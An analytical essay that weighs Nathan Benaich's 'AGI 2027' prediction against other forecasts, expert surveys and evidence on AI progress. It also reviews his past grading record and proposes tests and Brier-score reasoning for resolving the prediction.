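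The panel's opinions also seem to change slowly. In its first and eighth surveys, the institute asked members to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that, during the same period, Andrej Karpathy went in two months from calling AI agents "slop" that would need another decade of work to saying he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

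### Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website open to the public, have given much earlier dates. In April 2026, the reference site Longterm Wiki listed the Metaculus forecasts as a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2031. Those figures may already have been old, and they can't reflect anything that happened in the summer or autumn.

The criteria for Metaculus's main AGI question also make it a poor match for the others. They include general robotic abilities, so an AI that could do every office job but lacked those abilities would not qualify. But they don't require AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The people who choose to answer are also likely to be unusually interested in AI. If the 25 percent figure is right, AGI in 2027 is unlikely but a serious possibility.

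### Fast progress with slow effects

Some people who doubt "AGI 2027" offer no date of their own. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities.

Kapoor and his co-authors give medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. The conversation often ends there, but they want to know whether drug testing itself could become faster, for instance by simulating some of it on computers.

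Most of this concerns how much AGI in 2027 would matter rather than when it will arrive. If a laboratory finished a system in December 2027 that could do every job in the economy, and hospitals and courts then took twenty years to adopt it, Benaich would still have been right under his 2025 definition, which is based on what machines can do. He would have been wrong only under a definition based on economic effects, such as 10 percent annual growth. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already warned that readers drawn to their view by the disappointing launch of GPT-5 might have misunderstood it, since it never depended on models ceasing to improve.

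The part of Kapoor and colleagues' argument that does affect the date is their claim of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Epoch AI's test on its own employees' work supports the same conclusion. Benaich's glossary and LEAP's definition both cover open-ended work, so a widening gap is a reason to expect AGI later under either definition.

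People who expect AI to automate AI research can fairly reply to the point about institutions that an AI company doesn't need hospitals or courts to change before using a new model in its own research. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, pairs METR's finding about Anthropic's pace with another result from the same week: a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a quantum conjecture from 2008 by its third day. If such systems also discover how to train AI for open-ended work, the gap could close before the rest of society changes much.

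The reply is weaker on open-ended work, because a proof is among the easiest kinds of research to check, and working out how to train AI for messy tasks is also a messy task. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with newer models, and a paper that passed expert review would be good evidence against their view.

### Clean tasks and messy ones

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He accepts that METR's measurements show very rapid progress, with the length of task that AI can complete at a 50% success rate doubling about every four months. But the tasks are fairly well specified, and the people whose times serve as the human baseline were new to each one. Someone who already knew the software might sometimes need only a tenth of the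 time, which would make the AI look much less impressive.

Averages can also hide tasks that AI never completes. Wiblin cites METR's rule of thumb for tasks at the limit of a model's ability, where it succeeds half the time overall: the model always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. An employer can let the model retry the middle third but still needs a person for the last third.

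Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such projections with new data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80 percent reliability, task lengths estimated from the models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those implied by the original "AI 2027" scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

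On an exponential trend, a factor of 33 amounts to a delay of just over five doublings, or about 20 months at METR's recent rate. A factor of 111 amounts to about 27 months. Either would move a forecast of AGI from 2027 to 2029, which is still far from 2050. Naam's other finding is more worrying for Benaich. Between June and October 2026, the task length inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than in the projections, and if that continued, the delay would keep getting longer. But four months at one company is too short a period to establish a trend.

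Sceptics also have a poor record. In October 2025, according to Wiblin, many people in the industry thought agents couldn't do significant jobs until they became a hundred times more reliable or gained a major new ability such as continual learning. Within two months, Claude Opus 4.5 was completing substantial programming projects alone. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on the supposed obstacles, and more computing power, data and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) had been enough. This is a reason to be cautious about claiming that AGI must wait for a particular breakthrough, though it doesn't show that AI can do without lasting memory in every occupation.

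### The limits of scaling

Another reason to expect a later date is that the main method behind recent progress may be reaching its limits. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) convenes a panel of experts every five years to assess the field. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the twelve main conclusions of the study's third report, published in November. The first is that scaling, or building AI with ever more data and computing power, produced the chief advances of the past five years but is now "running into data and compute constraints". The panel thinks this is shifting progress towards reasoning and giving models more computing power while they answer.

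Constantin (2026) explains in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that new high-quality data is becoming scarce and that computing power for the leading models costs too much. The study's twelve panellists, led by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, expect the next phase to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

This is less a forecast of stagnation than Constantin's headline suggests. None of the twelve conclusions gives a date for AGI, and the last is that, if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the previous five. The panel doubts that one method can keep improving AI as it has, but leaves open how fast AI will improve by other means.

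The evidence from 2026 supports the panel on cost. By July, the price of renting an H100, a 2022 chip, had risen 50 percent since December, even though the world's supply of AI computing power was tripling every year. Wiblin suggests this was probably because AI's usefulness was growing even faster. The panel also writes that AI "is not yet paying its way", which is fair if one compares revenue with investment. Technology companies were on course to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and would need about that much revenue each year to earn a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached a sixth of that by July.

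But the constraints had not yet slowed progress. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, Epoch AI's capability index has risen two to three times as fast as before. Todd had argued in early 2025 that four sources of progress would last until 2028: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents. All four were still working in October 2026. According to Wiblin, one of the year's discoveries was that extra computing power at the answering stage had contributed less than people believed, which suggests that training still matters a great deal.

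How much the limits affect Benaich's prediction depends mainly on when they start to slow AI progress. A shortage of data or money in 2029 would be irrelevant to AGI in 2027, but it would matter much more to forecasters who expect AGI in the 2030s or later, since they are counting on decades of further progress.

### The forecasts side by side

The table lists the main forecasts roughly by date. SAR is AI that a company would choose over the world's best human AI researchers. TED-AI is AI that at least matches the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The LEAP percentages come from the multiplication above.

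| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benaich | AGI, undefined | 2027 | None given | Speed of recent progress |
| AI Futures Project | SAR | 2027 | Over 50%, without a deliberate slowdown | Models and trends |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | Before 2028 | 35–65%, without a deliberate slowdown | Models and trends |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | Judgement |
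| Marcus | AGI | Not by the end of 2027 | None given | Judgement |
| Amodei | Full recursive self-improvement | "Near future" | None given | Judgement, with inside knowledge |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | None given | Forecasters' judgement |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Superintelligence | Late 2028 | 50% | Naive extrapolation of research taste |
| Hassabis | AGI, strictly defined | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None given | Judgement, with inside knowledge |
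| Metaculus, April 2026 or earlier | General AI, including robotics | By 2027 | 25% | Combined public forecasts |
| Metaculus, April 2026 or earlier | General AI, including robotics | By 2031 | 50% | Combined public forecasts |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI, once most of the panel agrees | By 2047 | About 40% | Survey, spring 2026 |
| LEAP experts | AGI, once most of the panel agrees | By 2050 | About 40% | Survey, spring 2026 |

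Different definitions of AGI could explain most of the spread in forecasts between 2027 and 2029. Benaich's and Hassabis's forecasts, for example, may be only a year or two apart, and Hassabis uses a much stricter definition.

Differences in definition don't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and LEAP. TED-AI has to match the very best experts at virtually everything, which is harder than LEAP's requirement of beating the 90th percentile at nine tasks out of ten. If definitions caused the gap, TED-AI's date would be later than LEAP's, but it is decades earlier. LEAP also sets conditions on price, commercial release and the panel's agreement, which could make its date later. If they added five years, the fair comparison would be between TED-AI's probability before 2028, which is at least 35 percent, and LEAP's probability by the end of 2032, which is about 10 percent on the same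 even spread as before.

Some of the remaining gap is due to timing, because the AI Futures Project had read METR's report on Anthropic, while LEAP's members answered five months before it existed. Most of the gap looks like disagreement about whether AI's success at checkable work will soon extend to messy work, and whether automated research will bring that about. LEAP's data suggest that agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle this disagreement. Its members all answer identically worded questions, yet *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half the variation in their forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

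## Grading the prediction in 2027

Benaich will probably grade "AGI 2027" himself in October 2027, as a hit, partial or miss with a one-line reason. His earlier verdicts give some idea of which grade he would choose, but the hit rate calculated from them is not necessarily the chance that this prediction will come true.

### The record since 2018

Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, or 48 percent. Counting each of the 13 partials as half a hit raises the figure to 57 percent. The yearly totals come from the State of AI Report's accuracy page.

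| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |

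The 2025 set had a much lower share of full hits than earlier sets, in which 53 percent of predictions were hits. At that rate, a set of ten would produce two hits or fewer only about 4 percent of the time, so Benaich was either unlucky or had picked harder predictions. When the set came out, *The Year AI Went Industrial* described most of the predictions as "matters of course", whereas Mowshowitz (2025), in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, called them aggressive and reported a forecast by OpenAI's GPT-5-Pro that only about three would come true.

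The accuracy page's breakdown by subject leaves out the 2025 set. Adding those ten verdicts, with the labels from the State of AI Report scorecard, gives this:

| Subject | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 64% |
| Industry | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 68% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Geopolitics | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 43% |
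| Media | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Biology | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Talent and tools | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

"AGI 2027" is labeled a research prediction, and research is one of Benaich's better subjects, but there are few predictions to judge from. If the 69 predictions were a random sample of the kind he makes, the 95 percent confidence interval for his overall rate of full hits would be about 36 to 60 percent. For the 18 research predictions alone, it would be roughly a third to three-quarters.

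Even a precise rate would be little evidence about AGI, because none of the 69 predictions was that AGI would arrive. The rate also depends heavily on how difficult Benaich makes his predictions. When 31 forecasters answered Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), their median answer was four out of eight, and the result was five. Good forecasters would have given a higher number for a set half as ambitious.

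Benaich has also made four predictions that something would *not* happen, and all four were hits. He said that NVIDIA would fail to complete its purchase of Arm, that NVIDIA's challengers would not significantly weaken its position, that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, and that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments. Without these, his rate of full hits falls only slightly, to 45 percent, but predicting AGI is very different from predicting that something won't happen.

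The AI Forecast Ledger follows bolder claims, but it had settled only five by September 2026. One had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One success in five could easily come from a true rate of 5 percent or 50 percent. Earlier predictions of AGI don't help either. Those whose dates have passed have failed by any standard that Benaich could mean, but they would have failed even if AGI were due next month.

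### How Benaich has treated vague predictions

Benaich was strictest in grading the prediction about shopping agents. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* had explained in advance that only purchases completed by an agent would count towards the 5 percent threshold. The software company Salesforce had attributed about 20 percent of online holiday sales in 2025 to the influence of AI, including sales to people who only got advice from it. Benaich could have used that figure to claim a success, but he recorded a miss.

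Benaich was more lenient about China. He had predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on "a major leaderboard". Before the verdict, State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* had called for a lasting lead in broad ability and said that a narrow win on a subtask "does not clear the bar". Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat the leading American models on the evaluator Arena's test of front-end coding. Counterpoint Research (2026) placed it just behind two American models on the broader Artificial Analysis index. Benaich graded the prediction a hit, while acknowledging that Kimi K3 led on one task leaderboard and not overall.

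By the essay's standard, that should have been graded a partial at most. The verdict is defensible because the original wording required only a major leaderboard. But "AGI 2027" is even less specific, which makes it harder to hold him to, and by October 2027 some leaderboard or test will very likely show AI ahead of people at something impressive.

Benaich has sometimes graded leniently even when a prediction set numerical targets. In 2021 he and Hogarth predicted that small image models would match the best accuracy of the time, 90.88 percent, with a tenth of the parameters. Google's MaxViT reached 89.53 percent with about a fifth of the parameters, and the scorecard lists the prediction as a hit. A 2023 prediction that a large AI company would acquire a chip company also became a hit after the next edition broadened it to "acquires or builds". The scorecard notes this change, which is hard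 to reconcile with the team's promise on the accuracy page never to edit the original wording.

Mowshowitz quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who thought Benaich was too hard on himself and could have claimed seven or eight out of ten for the 2024 predictions instead of five. Mowshowitz considered five "tough but fair" and said he would have marked the report down for claiming seven. Taken together, the verdicts suggest that Benaich is honest about his reasons but inconsistent about how closely events must match a prediction's wording.

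Two predictions resemble "AGI 2027" more closely because they lacked a clear test:

- In 2018 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would "continue to dominate the discussion" without major alternatives. They gave it a partial, with the reason "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this."
- In 2025 Benaich predicted that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery from start to finish. Several groups reported discoveries. He gave this a partial too, because people did not broadly agree that the discoveries were significant.

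The accuracy page defines a partial as a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, for example because the event was too small. Lee also reports a rule that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them. Benaich applied this rule to his prediction that President Trump would issue an order against state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would strike it down. The order came within two months, according to State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, but no such ruling followed, so he graded the prediction a partial. Neither rule can be applied to "AGI 2027" because it states no conditions.

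If AI in October 2027 can do much more than it can now but experts still disagree about whether it is AGI, the two vague precedents suggest that the prediction will be graded a partial. A partial would count as half a success in the 57 percent figure, and perhaps as more in the publicity. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists the data-centre prediction first, although that prediction was graded a partial.

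Mowshowitz opened markets on the 2025 predictions on the site Manifold, to be settled by Benaich's own verdict. If Benaich gave none, Mowshowitz would put the exact wording to Anthropic's strongest model. A similar market on "AGI 2027" would have a clear answer, but its price would reflect what traders expected Benaich to write.

### Three possible tests

Benaich could still add a resolution criterion in a note on the scorecard. The table lists three that would work. All three run to the end of 2027 and exclude physical work, which makes them easier to meet than the definition in his 2025 glossary.

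| Test | "AGI 2027" is true if | Evidence to collect | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work tasks | One AI system matches the median experienced worker on at least 90 percent of 1,000 tasks, and on at least half the tasks from every occupation in the sample | AI and human work, graded blind, with costs and a log of any human help | System exists by 31 December 2027; grading ends by 31 March 2028 |
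| Expert panel | At least 20 of 30 experts, chosen before April 2027, vote that a system matches people across the full range of non-physical work | Hands-on access to the leading systems, then votes and written reasons | Secret vote in January 2028 on systems that existed by 31 December |
| Economic measure | AI completes at least half of the computer work that employees did in 2025, measured in hours, with no person doing or redoing it | A random survey of employers, with checks of their work records | Last quarter of 2027; results by mid-2028 |

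The task test fits the glossary best because it measures whether AI can do the work, even if employers haven't adopted it yet. The organisers would have to draw the tasks at random from real jobs and keep them secret. Some tasks should last a month, to show whether a system learns as it goes. The test by Hendrycks and colleagues would be cheaper because it already exists, but it measures ten mental abilities instead of performance on jobs.

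Chance could decide the result for a system near the threshold, especially if the sample is small. A system that could do exactly 90 percent of all such work would usually score between 88 and 92 percent on 1,000 random tasks, and between 86 and 94 percent on 200. A company could also refuse to submit its best unreleased model, in which case the organisers might record a miss even though the company had already built AGI.

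Short lists of tasks have a different weakness, in that they can be hard to score. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, have such a list. At the turn of 2026, Marcus wrote that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)" of its tasks. His count is out of date, but it shows that even one of the two people whose names are on the list was unsure whether systems had solved four tasks or none.

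A panel could handle cases that nobody anticipated, but its verdict would depend heavily on the voting threshold. If each of the 30 members independently had a 60 percent chance of voting yes, the panel would declare AGI about 82 percent of the time under a simple majority, but only about 29 percent of the time under the 20-vote threshold in the table. The choice of members could matter as much, because whoever picks them will know what most of them have already said about AGI. Experts may also be slow to endorse so large a claim, which would delay the panel's declaration.

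The economic measure would be the hardest to fake and probably the slowest to respond, because employers take time to adopt AI. It could also wrongly indicate AGI if AI took over huge volumes of simple work, such as routine customer service, while failing at everything difficult. As the shopping prediction showed, companies have reasons to blur the difference between work AI helped with and work it finished.

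Revenue would be a worse test, since it can rise sharply without AI becoming more general. According to Benaich, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer, and another 3.5-fold rise would take it past $350 billion. A broader test could look for the "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" described in *Beyond the AI Hype*, by the European think tank CFG, but such changes are hard to date, and historians still argue about when the industrial revolution began.

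#### If a laboratory declares AGI

A company could announce at a product launch that it had built AGI. Newspapers would repeat the claim, and Benaich could cite them. He should treat the announcement only as a reason to run a test, because the company would be choosing its own definition of AGI and would profit from the news.

Declarations that AGI has arrived are an awkward way to grade the prediction, as Forrester's in 2026 shows. Forrester at least used a definition it already had, and it complained that the industry kept extending its own. But if such a declaration is enough, AGI came a year too early for "AGI 2027" and Benaich was wrong because he was too cautious, which hardly anyone would accept.

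The task test is the best of the three, with a few outside experts to settle grading disputes. A team as small as Benaich's couldn't run the test alone. But this month the team could write one sentence saying which people AI has to match, at which work and by what date, and name five outsiders who will apply that standard.

### The autonomous research team as a partial check

Benaich also predicts that an autonomous AI team, setting its own agenda, will beat human-led model research given equal time and computing power. This prediction at least describes an event. If AGI requires that event, then the failure of this prediction would mean that "AGI 2027" was wrong too.

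However, AGI could arrive without an AI team beating a human-led one. An AI that matches people wouldn't necessarily beat them, and the opponents here are stronger than ordinary people. "Human-led" doesn't exclude AI, so the human team can presumably use the same models and add human judgement. The AI team wins only if it does better without a person in charge. That takes better research judgement than good human researchers have, which AGI as defined in the glossary doesn't require. Computing power complicates the comparison further, because the AI team needs some of it to think and people don't, although the AI team can work while people sleep.

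A win would not establish AGI either, since a team that excels at AI research could still fail at other office work. It could do so only under a definition of AGI based on AI research. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades the claim of "AGI by 2027" in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, and takes it to mean that models do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. In mid-2026 it left the claim open, because nobody had demonstrated autonomous research from start to finish. A clear win by an AI team would come close to proving Aschenbrenner right, and Benaich's two words could also have that meaning.

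So the two predictions are logically independent under most definitions, but one is still evidence about the other. Suppose a reader gives AGI in 2027 a 30 percent chance, and thinks an AI team has a 70 percent chance of winning if AGI arrives and 20 percent if it doesn't. A win should then raise the reader's estimate of AGI to 60 percent, and no win should lower it to about 14 percent. These inputs are invented, but anyone who thinks the two predictions are connected will adjust their estimate in the same directions.

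The check works only if people can agree on who won, which Lee rates as hard. A single win could be luck, so the organisers should ask for a series. If the two teams were equally good, the AI team would win one contest half the time but five in a row only 1 time in 32. The organisers should also measure the results on tests that neither team has seen.

A grader would also need to check whether the AI team was autonomous. In an essay on AI and scientific discovery, the State of AI Report team noted that people had chosen the problem behind an AI agent's machine-verified result, written the program that scored the answers and decided that the result mattered. If people did any of this for the AI team, the team would not have set its own agenda. Claude's current work at Anthropic wouldn't qualify, because researchers set the tasks.

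Even an outcome that sounds definite can be disputed. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster discusses her prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She first decided that events had refuted it, then found the matter more ambiguous than she had assumed. A contest between research teams has no equivalent of journal editors, who accept or reject papers, so it would have to set up its own judges.

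### What the missing probability hides

The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome (1 if the prediction comes true, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better.

| Stated chance of AGI in 2027 | Score if AGI arrives | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Any of these three forecasters could have written "AGI 2027". The penalty for a miss would be about twenty times as large for the first as for the third. The first would also have to rethink their view of AI, while the third would not, having expected to be wrong. Benaich's readers can't tell which of the three he resembles, so they won't know how much a miss should lower their trust in him.

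The score also rewards people for stating what they believe. If the true chance is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* will score (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) on average. The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong number, which a forecaster avoids by stating no number at all. The second term is the same whatever number the forecaster states. With a true chance of 30 percent, the expected score is 0.57 for someone who says 90 percent, 0.25 for someone who says 50 percent, and 0.21 for someone who says 30 percent.

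The 2025 predictions show how much difference this makes, because Mowshowitz published two AI models' probabilities for all ten. If only full hits count as having happened, GPT-5-Pro's average score was 0.16 and Anthropic's Sonnet's was 0.13. (Mowshowitz quoted one prediction in a looser form, which affects the averages only slightly.) Benaich stated his predictions without probabilities, so his score depends on what probability he meant. If he meant 90 percent each time, he averaged 0.65, far worse than either model. At 50 percent he averaged 0.25, and at 20 percent he averaged 0.16, the same as GPT-5-Pro.

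A partial verdict would make "AGI 2027" even harder to learn from. Under the half-credit rule, the outcome *o* would be 0.5. Someone who had given AGI a 90 percent chance and someone who had given it 10 percent would both score 0.16, while someone who had said 50 percent would get a perfect score of zero.
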